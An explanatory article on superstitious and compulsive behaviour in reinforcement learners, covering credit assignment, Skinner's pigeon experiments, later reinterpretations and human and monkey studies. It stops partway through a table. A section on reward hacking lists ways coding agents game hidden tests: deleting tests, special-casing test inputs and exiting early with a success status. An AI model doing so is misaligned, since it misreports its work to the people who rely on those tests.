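# Superstitious and compulsive behaviour in reinforcement learners

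## What superstition and compulsion mean in a learning agent

A reinforcement learner is an animal, person or computer program that changes how often it acts in a given way according to the rewards and punishments that follow. This usually makes its behaviour more effective, but sometimes it strengthens an action that doesn't change the chance of the outcome. Repeating such an action is called superstitious behaviour. Compulsive behaviour is repeating an action more than is useful, to the learner's detriment, usually to prevent harm or remove doubt. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described superstition in pigeons in 1948, and programs that learn from reward have since shown something much like it.

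*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Invest, a video game in which the player collects a few coins and can hand points over to one of three bankers. The Green Banker takes 3 points, disappears, and returns 30 time steps later with 5. All five trained agents learnt to invest with the Green Banker, but each then ran to a far corner of the board, waited there until the points arrived, and ran back to invest again. The corner has no effect on the payout, and an agent that stayed near the banker could reinvest sooner and score more.

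The points gained are the reward. The points lost on investing are a punishment, which most programs treat as a negative reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To improve its policy, the agent keeps value estimates of how much reward it expects after a given situation or action. The prediction error is the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected, and the agent learns by adjusting its estimates to reduce this error. The hard part is credit assignment, deciding which earlier actions a reward or punishment should strengthen or weaken. In Invest, the loss comes immediately but the gain comes 30 steps later, long after the agent has moved on to other actions.

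### How credit reaches a useless action

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, use one form of update again and again:

Q ← Q + α (R − Q)

Here Q is the estimated value of an action, R is the reward that just followed it, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0 rises to 0.1 after a reward of 1, and to 0.19 after another reward of 1. If the next try goes unrewarded, the estimate falls to 0.171.

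That rule deals only with a reward that comes straight after the action. For longer sequences many programs add an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that determines how much credit each receives when a prediction error arrives. In its simplest form for actions, each step runs as follows:

1. Multiply every action's trace e by γλ, then add 1 to the trace of the action just taken.
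2. Compute the prediction error δ = R + γQ(next action) − Q(action just taken).
3. Change every estimate in proportion to its trace: Q ← Q + αδe.

The discount rate γ sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one, and λ sets how fast the memory of past actions fades. This memory fades at the same rate whether the prediction error is positive or negative. One model of compulsion instead uses different rates for reward and punishment.

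Suppose a machine has a lever that pays one coin after a short delay and a button that does nothing. An agent pulls the lever and happens to press the button while it waits. Let α = 0.1, γ = 1 and λ = 0.8. Every estimate starts at 0, and the agent clears its traces after each coin.

| Step | Reward | Prediction error | Trace of lever | Trace of button | Value of lever | Value of button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
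| Round 1, pull lever | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1, press button | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Round 2, pull lever | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.10 |
| Round 2, press button | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.19 |

The dead button ends up with more credit than the lever that produced the reward, because the button was pressed later. A shorter memory of past actions makes this worse. In their basic form, two common methods, Q-learning and SARSA, update only the value of the last action before the reward, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains in its section on assigning credit and blame. Under such a method, the button would get all the credit for the first coin, and the lever would start to gain credit only in the second round.

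If the rounds go on like this, both estimates climb towards 1, and in a sense both are correct, since a coin does follow the button every time. But the agent lacks a good estimate for standing still after the lever. If it has never tried that, the estimate stays at 0, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will keep pressing the button forever. If it sometimes tries standing still, that estimate also climbs to 1 and the two options tie. The tie breaks only if there is a penalty for pressing. With a penalty of 0.05 per press, the button is worth 0.95, and an agent that has sampled both options often enough will stop pressing it.

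Bontrager and colleagues explain the corner in Invest in much the same way. They suppose that the agent wandered off after investing and happened to be in that spot when the payout came. Training strongly favours investing, because an agent that stops loses its income. It puts little pressure on where the agent waits, because a poor spot only delays the next investment. When the researchers repeated the training, the agent picked a different spot, which fits an accidental origin. However, the walk to the corner takes about as long as the banker's absence, so the agent may be using it to time the wait. The corner would still have no effect on the payout, but the walk might help an agent that otherwise handles delays badly.

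### Superstition as zero contingency

Whether an action is superstitious depends on what would happen without it. The usual measure is contingency, the probability of the outcome when the learner acts minus its probability when the learner does not. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, varied the two probabilities separately. Volunteers could press a space bar or not, and each second a computer either paid out 25 pence or did not. In one condition, pressing paid with probability 0.6 and not pressing never paid, so the contingency was 0.6. In another, both paid with probability 0.6, so the contingency was zero and pressing gained the volunteers nothing extra. In a third, only not pressing paid, so the contingency was negative. The 27 healthy volunteers pressed in 62%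 of the seconds in the first condition and 29% in the second.

A reward is contingent if its probability depends on what the learner does, and non-contingent if it arrives regardless. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner allowed that "contingent upon a response" might mean only that the reward follows the response. This looser usage can make his paper seem to contradict later ones, although it does not.

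Intermittent reward follows an action only some of the time, as in both of the 0.6 conditions above. It can hide the fact that an action has no effect on reward, because a learner used to being rewarded on only some tries cannot conclude much from one unrewarded try. If coins arrive at random after one step in five, whatever the agent does, the basic update will keep the estimate for any action the agent continues to take hovering around 0.2, rising by about 0.08 after a lucky step and falling by about 0.02 after each of the others. This estimate accurately predicts how often coins arrive but carries no information about what causes them. An agent that starts all its estimates at 0 and always takes the action with the highest estimate will forever repeat whichever action the first coin happened to follow, because unrewarded tries shrink that action's estimate but never bring it back to 0.

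The two probabilities in the contingency have to come from intervention, since a record of what the learner chose to do can mislead. In an example about scurvy, *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the health of sailors who happen to eat fruit, written P(Y | X = fruit), from the health of a crew whose members all have to eat it, written P(Y | do(X = fruit)). The two can differ greatly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a casino whose slot machines adjust their odds to the gambler's sobriety and to which machine is blinking. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine, but they win 30% of the time when they are assigned a machine regardless of inclination. In do-notation, an action is superstitious with respect to some outcome if the learner keeps doing it even though the outcome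 is equally likely under do(act) and do(withhold).

This definition leaves out belief, which some writers would object to. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* treats superstitions primarily as beliefs, which may or may not show in what a person does. Skinner wrote only that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation". His wording is easier to apply across species and to machines, and even in people, behaviour can differ from belief. Vaghi and colleagues also tested 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition marked by intrusive thoughts and repeated acts such as washing or checking. The patients pressed more than the healthy volunteers when pressing helped only a little, although they judged its effect about as accurately. They also pressed somewhat more when pressing had no effect, but that difference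 could be due to chance.

### Compulsion, and where caution stops

Psychiatrists do not agree on what compulsion is. Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019), in *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, found nine original definitions in 28 articles. Six mention repetition and five mention bad consequences. Their own definition centres on the feeling of having to perform the act, together with awareness that the act does not serve one's overall goal. By that standard, somebody who flicks a light switch for two hours a day, enjoys it and could stop at any time is not compulsive. *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* takes the same view and objects to inferring compulsion from persistence under punishment, since many people with compulsive disorders can hold back for a while when the consequences would be bad. The objection is fair for people, but the article goes too far in suggesting that hardly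 any definition requires persistence despite harm, because one of the nine consists of exactly that.

Researchers cannot test whether a rat feels that it has to act. Luigjes and colleagues accept that an animal which carries on despite foot shocks shows repetition and conflict with its goals, while the feeling goes untested. The feeling cannot be tested in programs either, so "compulsive" here means only that an agent keeps repeating a behaviour after it has stopped being useful, and that the repetition leaves the agent worse off. Terms such as OCD, ritual and checking likewise describe patterns of behaviour when researchers apply them to software, and are not diagnoses.

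Compulsion differs from superstition in that the action may work, at least the first time. Suppose a door has a 10% chance of being unlocked, an unlocked door carries an average penalty of 100, and each check carries a penalty of 1 and catches 90% of unlocked doors. The first check cuts the expected loss from 10 to 1, so it is well worth making. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it saves only 0.9, slightly less than its penalty. The tenth saves almost nothing. If each check catches only half of unlocked doors, the first three are all worth making. Identifying a compulsion therefore requires knowing how reliable each check is and how large the penalty for an error would be, because the number of repetitions isn't enough.

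By the same reasoning, some actions that look superstitious in a single case are not. Fleeing from a branch that resembles a snake achieves nothing on that occasion. But as *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* points out, fleeing wastes only a little energy, while failing to flee from a real snake can be fatal. Whether the behaviour is superstitious therefore depends on how the policy of fleeing from snake-like things performs over all the occasions on which it applies, including those with real snakes.

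### Why reward hacking is something else

Reward hacking is easy to confuse with superstition, because in both cases a trained agent does something that looks pointless to its designer. In reward hacking, however, the action earns the reward, so training strengthens it just as it would a real solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. It also cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the one the designer cares about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its anecdotes of reward hacking into agents that game the training signal and agents that break the intended limits of their environment. For programming tasks where hidden tests decide the reward, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists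 deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

Reward hacking and superstition differ in their contingency with the reward, meaning whether the action changes the chance of getting it. A coding agent that deletes the tests is hacking the reward, because this raises its chance of a passing grade without making a correct program any more likely. A superstitious action doesn't change the chance of a passing grade. Writing long answers is reward hacking if a language model does it because its grader gives them higher scores, but superstition if length doesn't affect the score and long answers merely happened to coincide with good ones in training.

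*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes both problems in one commercial project. Every member of a team got the same reward, so a player could receive points for a teammate's goal while doing something irrelevant. The developers treated superstition as a known hazard of this scheme. To prevent it, they enlarged the batch, the amount of experience used in each update, since accidental pairings of action and reward tend to average out over a large batch. They also tried rewarding the agents for skating along the walls, and the agents unlearned scoring and skated on the walls instead. A larger batch would not fix this, because wall skating really did earn the reward.

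### What it takes to call an action useless

A withholding test gives direct evidence of whether an action affects an outcome. The experimenter prevents the action on some randomly chosen trials, allows it on the rest, keeps everything else the same and compares how often the outcome occurs. Small samples can mislead. If a reward arrives on 30% of trials regardless of the action, 20 trials with the action and 20 without will often show a difference of 15 percentage points by chance. With 2,000 trials of each, the typical difference falls to about 1.5 points. The trials must also include the situations in which the action could matter, because a test without any fires would make a smoke alarm look useless.

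An agent prevented from doing one thing will do another, so the experimenter has to choose the replacement carefully. Skinner recognised this when he wrote that, strictly, the food would come as often if the pigeon "did something else". In Invest, an agent kept out of its corner might run into the Red Banker and lose 7 points, which would make it look as if staying in the corner had protected its score. Making the agent wait on an empty square is a fairer comparison.

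When nobody can block an action cleanly, the next best option is to change the cue that triggers it. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, use the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and comes to rely on it. Moving out of earshot shows that the sun rises whether or not they hear the rooster. For an AI agent, the cue may be an irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as a piece of formatting. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds or removes such a feature and compares how often the agent calls a tool. A difference in call rates shows that the feature triggers the call. Judging whether the call was useless also requires comparing the answers with and without the cue, because an unnecessary call often leaves the final answer no worse.

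## Skinner's pigeons and the later experiments that reinterpreted them

In 1948 Skinner described what hungry pigeons do when food arrives on a timer. He kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a ritual so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it:

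- One bird turned anticlockwise, making two or three turns between feedings.
- One kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.
- One tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar.
- Two swung the head and body from side to side like a pendulum.
- One made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

None of these movements had been noticeable before the timed feeding began. The other two birds did nothing clear-cut.

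Everyone in the later dispute accepts that the food would have come whatever the birds did, but they disagree about where the rituals came from. Skinner thought the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived, so almost any action could become a ritual. His critics think frequent food brings out behaviour that pigeons already use to find and eat it. If so, there should be only a few kinds of ritual, similar from bird to bird and predictable from how the species feeds.

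### Skinner's feedback loop

Skinner's explanation runs as follows, taking the head-tossing bird as the example:

1. The bird happens to be tossing its head when the hopper appears.
2. The food makes it toss its head more often.
3. Since the bird now spends more of its time tossing, the next delivery is more likely to coincide with a toss.
4. Each coincidence strengthens the habit again, while tosses that bring no food weaken it. A ritual forms if the strengthening outpaces the weakening.

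A simple model makes the last step more precise. Let p be the share of its time that the bird spends tossing. If a delivery coincides with a toss, p rises by a(1 − p), and if it misses, p falls by bp. A coincidence has probability p, so the average change per delivery is

p · a(1 − p) − (1 − p) · bp = p(1 − p)(a − b)

The habit therefore tends to grow whenever a hit counts for more than a miss (a > b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a bird with average luck would go from tossing a tenth of the time to half the time in 23 deliveries, or just under six minutes at one delivery every 15 seconds. This process involves no judgement about causes, although pigeons can learn to make such judgements about their own pecks.

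Skinner expected short intervals to work best, for two reasons. He thought that a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew would all show the bird near the hopper in much the same position, while a hundred taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage. Two deliveries in quick succession are therefore more likely to reinforce the same action. A long interval also leaves room for more unrewarded repetitions, which means a larger b in the model. In practice, fifteen seconds worked very well and a minute much less well. The interval mattered less once a ritual had formed. When Skinner lengthened it to two minutes for one bird, the bird kept responding at a high rate.

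Another bird got food once a minute for many hours, and its ritual slowly changed. A sharp movement of the head to the left grew until the whole body turned, and eventually the main feature was a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner recorded the hops mechanically. The bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds after eating and then hopped rapidly until the next delivery. After he switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped. The hop came back when he restarted the timer. He then withheld food until the hopping died out again and restarted the timer once more. This time the bird took to walking about the cage and never hopped again, as would be expected if chance picks the ritual.

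Skinner granted that pigeons do fairly predictable things at a given time after eating, so delivering food every 15 seconds amounts to "basing our reinforcement upon a limited set of responses". He took the variety among his birds as evidence that accident determined which of these responses each bird came to repeat. But he gave few details about when in the interval each bird performed its ritual. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists this among several gaps in the report, along with the number of sessions. The timing is crucial because accidental reward can only strengthen what a bird is doing when food arrives or just before.

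### Recording behaviour second by second

Staddon and Simmelhag filled this gap in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971). Simmelhag watched each pigeon and pressed buttons to record when it performed any of 16 activities, such as preening, flapping its wings or putting its head in the hopper. Four birds got free food on two schedules, one every 12 seconds and the other at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. For comparison, two of these birds later had to earn their food by pecking a lit key, with the first peck after 12 seconds producing food. Two other birds worked only on this schedule.

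On the 12-second schedule each bird settled into a small number of fixed sequences. For the first six to eight seconds after eating it might turn in circles, flap, peck the floor or step along the wall. These behaviours, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, varied from bird to bird. The terminal response followed, a single activity that usually continued until the food arrived. In all four birds this was pecking at the wall that held the hopper. One bird had settled on putting its head in the hopper under the earlier, irregular schedule, but it changed to pecking after the switch to 12 seconds.

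Interim activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. Some of the rituals Skinner saw may have been interim activities, since these are often more striking to watch than the terminal response, especially early in training. But his hopping bird hopped more and more as the minute went on, as one would expect of a terminal response.

The birds had clearly learnt when food was likely. The irregular schedule had no gaps between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get no food until at least 21. Two birds pecked slightly less during that stretch, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles. Requiring the birds to peck for food made little difference. One bird was switched directly from free food to food it had to earn by pecking, and it kept almost the same sequence of activities. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested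 that the requirement to peck a key may largely determine where a pigeon pecks, and have less effect on how or how often it pecks.

All the birds ended up pecking, whereas accidental rewards should have given different birds different rituals. This is evidence against accident, but it is not conclusive. *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) summarises the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's argument that accidental rewards strengthen whatever an animal already does most. Pigeons peck a great deal, so accidents would often favour pecking.

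This defence fails for the pigeon known as Bird 49. In its first seven sessions, Bird 49 did little except keep its head in the hopper, and by Steele's reading it did so for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food. Under Skinner's loop, this habit should have kept getting stronger. Around the eighth session, pecking at the wall replaced it almost at once, although the bird had not pecked the wall in earlier sessions and so food had not been following that behaviour. Two other birds also favoured the hopper at first and later switched to pecking. In *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis* (2020), Staddon still treats Bird 49 as the decisive case, and says that he and Simmelhag replicated Skinner's result but showed that his conclusion was wrong.

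The obvious alternative was stimulus substitution, an idea from Pavlov's work in which an animal responds to a signal for food as it would to the food itself. Here the signal is the time since the last meal, and pigeons peck at food, so they peck when food is due. Two other experiments supported this explanation. Brown and Jenkins found in 1968 that pigeons start pecking a key if it lights up for a few seconds before each feeding. A year later, Williams and Williams found that pigeons keep pecking the key even when every peck cancels the food. Staddon and Simmelhag nevertheless thought that substitution could not account for everything. It doesn't explain why a bird would peck at a wall, and another researcher had got pigeons to peck a key that signalled relief from electric shock, even though such relief does not obviously provoke pecking.

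### Accident, substitution or foraging

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas compared accidental reward and stimulus substitution with a third hypothesis, their own proposal that frequent food elicits the species' appetitive behaviour, the whole range of searching, approaching and handling that normally leads up to eating. They ran nine experiments, most of them with four female White Carneaux pigeons. The birds usually got food every 15 seconds in a chamber much larger than standard, and observers classified their behaviour every three seconds.

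The first four birds behaved in much the same way within two sessions. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. Then they came back to the wall around it, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts until the next delivery. Timberlake and Lucas called this "wall-directed behaviour". None of the birds pecked the wall.

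Skinner had seen nearly all of these movements but had described them as the separate rituals of separate birds. Timberlake and Lucas think that he was looking at pieces of one common pattern. Their own scoring pushes in the opposite direction, however. It puts stepping, bumping and bobbing under a single heading, and they acknowledge that some birds scratched more while others swung their necks more. Scored movement by movement, the same birds would have looked less alike. Their case is stronger where they changed the connection between behaviour and food:

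| Change in procedure | Expected if accidental reward sustains the ritual | What the four birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward pecking or turning for three days, then give free food | The trained action persists, because food keeps coinciding with it | The trained action declined rapidly and wall-directed behaviour replaced it |
| Withhold food for 12 sessions, then restart the timer | New accidents produce new rituals | The usual wall-directed behaviour returned |
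| Deliver food as soon as the bird has stayed near the hopper for three seconds | Wall-directed behaviour increases sharply | No consistent increase |
| Cancel the next delivery if the bird goes near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour does not take hold | It emerged in all four birds, then declined in three |

The clearest evidence comes from cancelling the food when a bird stood at the wall, because the meals can hardly have drawn the birds there if standing there lost them their meals. Three of the four birds stopped. One of these stood off to the side instead, and the other two circled or bobbed towards the middle of the chamber. Timberlake and Lucas had seen both patterns in birds given free food, which suggests that the penalty moved the birds from one existing behaviour to another. The fourth bird kept standing at the wall.

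Two of the other results are weaker evidence against Skinner than they seem. Birds on free food were usually already at the wall when the hopper came up, so accidental reward would have strengthened that behaviour almost every time, and making food depend on it could add little. The birds also resumed their old behaviour when the timer was restarted after extinction, but Skinner's hopping bird did the same after its first extinction and changed only after its second. Timberlake and Lucas extinguished the behaviour once, so their birds never reached the point at which his switched.

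They also tried to reproduce the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag had found. Raising the hopper for only two seconds, as in the earlier study, did not produce it. One of four White King pigeons, a different breed, pecked persistently. When four new Carneaux had 50 sessions instead of the usual 20, two came to peck in about a fifth of the observations, one from about the 20th session and the other from about the 45th. Even those two spent more time on other wall-directed movements. Stimulus substitution does not easily explain these results, because pecking is how pigeons eat and should have appeared first. The results do not weaken the case against accidental reinforcement in the same way, since the birds still behaved similarly to one another.

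In the last experiment, the food came from a hole in the middle of the floor instead of from the wall. Two of the four birds walked around the centre of the chamber with their heads bobbing towards the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. A third mostly stepped and bobbed at a side wall, and the fourth did some of each. Timberlake and Lucas interpret the circling as foraging. Seeds tend to lie in patches, so a pigeon that has just found one does well to search nearby. Water tends to stay in one place, and pigeons given water at timed intervals remain near the source after drinking. The wall-directed behaviour is harder to interpret. Timberlake and Lucas note that young pigeons step, bump and bob in a similar way when begging their parents for food, but leave the question open.

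If the pigeons circled because they tend to walk on after finding food, the behaviour was useless only in the experimenters' cage, where the next meal always came from the same hole. Walking on is a good policy across the situations in which pigeons normally eat, just as fleeing from anything that resembles a snake is a good policy even though some of those things are harmless.

In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) gave timed food to male and female pigeons, and then to roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. The comparison of the sexes confirmed the difference in response patterns between earlier studies, so part of the disagreement over pecking may come from which birds each laboratory used. Individual birds did not develop their own rituals in any of the four experiments. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent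 schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022), the doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging. Accidental reinforcement alone does not explain why species would differ in this way. A defender of Skinner has to assume that each species brings different behaviour to the cage, which concedes much of the critics' argument.

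### What remains of accidental reward

Skinner stood by his finding. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he wrote that he was "quite sure" of the observation and had repeated it many times, "often as a surefire lecture demonstration". He said a hungry pigeon that got food every 20 seconds would soon show a ritual of "unpredictable topography" (physical form). In another passage on the Foundation's site, he counted accidental reward among the best evidence for the power of conditioning and suggested that Staddon and Simmelhag might have challenged it for that reason.

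There is little reason to doubt what Skinner saw, since later researchers saw pigeons do such things too. But both explanations predict that a pigeon in a lecture hall will perform some ritual. They differ on whether the ritual's form is unpredictable, and testing this requires scoring many birds in the same way and comparing them, which even a series of reliable demonstrations doesn't do.

Skinner's side has better support from experiments that first train an action and then deliver food whatever the animal does. Cuellar describes one by Herrnstein and Morse, in which a pigeon earned food by pecking a lit disc, with at least 11 seconds between rewards. After nine sessions, the food came every 11 seconds whether or not the bird pecked. Its pecking fell slightly but remained substantial over the next 21 sessions. Neuringer reported that three rewarded pecks were enough to establish a superstition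 of this kind.

However, Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many similar studies pecking declined once the food became free, often to almost nothing. In some of the studies where it persisted, coloured lights were present, and lights that precede food can elicit pecking by themselves. Timberlake and Lucas add that pecking a lit key is close to a pigeon's natural way of getting food, so regular food may sustain it without accidental reinforcement. Regular food did not sustain turning in circles just before a delivery, and in their own pretrained birds the turning soon declined. An action unrelated to feeding would therefore be a better test of accidental reinforcement, because its persistence would be harder to attribute to the food itself.

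Coincidence may affect when an animal acts more than what it does. In 1957 Morse and Skinner described what they called a second type of superstition. They trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc, and a peck could earn food about once every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour the disc turned blue for four minutes. The colour had no bearing on the food, but in some cases pecking came to speed up during the blue periods, and in others it dropped to a low level. Their explanation, quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* page, is that a stimulus present when a response earns food can gain control over that response even if it was there by coincidence. They called the speeding up a "positive sensory superstition". Only the change in rate was superstitious, because the pecking itself earned food, unlike the rituals of pigeons fed on a timer.

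Cuellar repeated the procedure with two pigeons, a red light and more frequent food. Each bird pecked faster under the light at some stages and slower at others, though one was fairly consistent while the other went back and forth. These reversals fit an explanation based on chance pairings, but two birds provide only thin evidence. The objection that lights elicit pecks applies to the faster pecking but doesn't explain the slower pecking. Cuellar thinks the unfamiliar light made the birds hesitate at first, and that food which happened to arrive during or just after a slow period then maintained the hesitation.

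Many therapists deliver attention or treats on a timer to reduce harmful or disruptive behaviour, a method called noncontingent reinforcement. If accidental reward were as powerful as Skinner thought, their clients should regularly develop odd rituals or continue the behaviour being treated. Ingvarsson and Fernandez find little evidence of lasting effects on previously rewarded behaviour, and observe that practitioners seldom seem to worry about either outcome. However, new rituals could go unnoticed if nobody records them. A leading textbook of applied behaviour analysis still presents the 1948 experiment as a powerful demonstration of accidental reward.

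The two explanations are partly compatible. Staddon and Simmelhag kept a role for reward. They proposed that an animal's evolution, past and surroundings supply a limited set of behaviours, and that consequences then eliminate the less successful ones. Accidental reward could still favour one behaviour in that set over another, much as random rewards can amplify habits that a language model acquired in pretraining. Timberlake and Lucas also accept that consequences shape the details. Their birds trained to turn moved about more when given free food than those trained to peck, even though neither group kept up the trained action.

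Timberlake and Lucas are more doubtful that feeding first produces the behaviour and accidental pairings with food then maintain it. If this were so, birds should start out alike and diverge as each experienced different pairings. They had the impression that the opposite happened, with movements varying more at first and later settling into the common pattern. They admit that they could not evaluate this precisely, and four birds per experiment are too few to do so. A study that followed several dozen pigeons of one breed and sex from their first session, scoring every movement separately, could show whether they converge or diverge.

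## People, pigeons and monkeys judging whether they caused a reward

A ritual alone does not show whether a pigeon treats its movements as the cause of the food. Experimenters can ask people what they think they caused, and have found ways to test pigeons' judgements too. An illusion of control is a person's mistaken sense of influencing a chance outcome. *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) traces the term to Ellen Langer, who in 1975 defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. An experiment may find this illusion without superstitious behaviour, or the reverse.

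### Students paid on a timer

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, gave 20 students three large levers and did not ask them to do anything in particular. A counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, at exact intervals for some students and on average for others, and a red lamp and a buzzer marked each point. Three coloured signals also appeared, with no consistent relation to the points. Only three students developed a persistent superstition. One settled into a pattern of lever pulls, and another kept touching things in the booth.

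A much larger share of Skinner's pigeons, six of eight, formed rituals than of Ono's students. The difference may have little to do with species, because Ono's intervals were two to four times as long as Skinner's usual 15 seconds, and a point on a counter matters less to a student than grain does to a hungry bird.

*Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) showed that coincidence can keep people pressing a button that does nothing. Presses on one button earned a reward about every 30 seconds, and presses on a second button never did. People often kept pressing the second button because a rewarded press on the first tended to follow soon afterwards. When the experimenters enforced a delay between a press on the second button and the next rewarded press, the useless pressing decreased or stopped. This is better evidence for misplaced credit than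 merely observing a ritual, because the experimenters tested the supposed cause by removing it. Yet some people who had the delay from the start still developed complex superstitions, so closeness in time was not the only cause.

Superstition can also form when something unpleasant ends. Aeschleman, Rosen and Williams (2003) compared non-contingent positive reinforcement, in which something welcome appears, with non-contingent negative reinforcement, in which something unwelcome goes away. Words such as "good" and "bad" came and went on a computer screen whatever the volunteers did, and the volunteers estimated how much control they had. Benvenuti and colleagues report that superstition appeared with both kinds of reinforcement. However, the disappearance of the word "bad" is a very mild relief, and the ratings measure the illusion of control more directly than they measure any habit.

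Benvenuti and colleagues tracked both superstitious clicking and the illusion of control over three sessions. Ten volunteers worked alone, and in each session of about six and a half minutes they could click a coloured rectangle. Points arrived only while the rectangle was one of its two colours, at irregular times and regardless of the clicks. Most people clicked less from session to session. Their average rating of their own control fell from 4.6 out of 10 after the first session to 2.3 after the second and stayed there. One person clicked more than ten times as fast as the typical volunteer throughout and finished with a rating of 8.

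Another 28 volunteers worked in chains, each watching the previous player for a session and then taking over. The first in each chain watched a confederate who clicked whenever the colour that brought points was showing. The clicking passed down all four chains, at higher rates than among people who worked alone. In chains where the colours stayed the same from player to player, ratings of control were clearly higher as well. But each member played for only one session, and most lone players were still clicking at that stage, so a chain can preserve a superstition simply by replacing people before they have time to lose it.

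### Why more reward feels like more control

Tasks with levers or rectangles give subjects little room to invent their own behaviour. In *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024) had 281 people play 100 rounds of a game in which they typed any sequence they liked using four keys and then learnt whether they had found gems. The sequence had no effect on the result. The players were split into five groups, whose average chances of winning were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. About half of the players also predicted their chance of winning on every round and rated their control every ten rounds, while the rest gave ratings only at the end.

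Perceived control rose with the reward rate up to about 50% and then levelled off. Players' estimates of the reward rate predicted their ratings of control better than the true rate did. They overestimated low rates and underestimated high ones, which may partly explain the levelling off.

The players' choices suggest how the illusion of control arises. Players tended to repeat a sequence after a win and change it after a loss. The difference was at least 15 percentage points in every group except the 90% group, where it was small enough to be due to chance. Players with larger differences also reported more control. In the groups that won less often, players tried many sequences, whereas in the groups that won more often, they settled on a small set and expected a new sequence to do worse than an old one. Players who settled on a small set were unlikely to find out that a new sequence would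 have worked just as well.

The two kinds of rating were also linked. High predictions of reward over ten rounds tended to be followed by a high control rating, and a high control rating by higher predictions over the next ten rounds, even after allowing for the earlier predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest that each causes the other, which would be a loop in belief comparable to Skinner's loop in behaviour. But the study manipulated neither rating, and a third factor, such as a player's mood, could have affected both. Players who made predictions throughout ended with more accurate estimates of the reward rate and a lower sense of control than those who only played, which hints that the loop can be weakened. The players who made predictions were recruited earlier, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

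People who scored higher on everyday superstition or on schizotypy (a tendency towards unusual perceptions and beliefs) also reported more control, as did people who generally believe they control their own lives.

### Monkeys that ranked unranked pictures

A simple reward learner repeats choices that were rewarded. In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) looked for a superstition that such a learner could not produce. Three rhesus monkeys saw two pictures at a time and touched one of them. Each session used two new sets of five pictures. One set had a hidden order, from A at the top to E at the bottom, and touching the higher picture always earned a reward, while the other set had no order. Pairs from the two sets were mixed together, and nothing marked which set a pair came from. The monkeys trained on four pairs from each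 set and then saw all ten possible pairs from each.

For the unordered set the experimenters used two reward schedules in different sessions. Under the neutral schedule, every choice paid with the same probability, matched to the monkey's recent success on the ordered set, which came to about 75%. Under the discouraging schedule, the chance of reward depended on how long the monkey had left a picture alone:

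P(reward) = 1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹

Here n is the number of trials on which the monkey has not chosen the picture since last picking it. A monkey shown the same two pictures over and over would win 30% of the time by sticking with one and 51% by alternating. Under the neutral schedule, favouring one picture is only a superstition, but under the discouraging schedule it also means the monkey gets less water.

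The monkeys formed rankings anyway, under both schedules. Jin and colleagues measured a ranking by how steeply the inferred positions of the five pictures fell from first to last. Even random choices produce some slope, because any five noisy numbers slope downward when sorted from highest to lowest. The team also ran a Q-learning program with the basic update rule.

| Schedule for the unordered set | Random choices | Q-learning program | Monkeys |
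|---|---|---|---|
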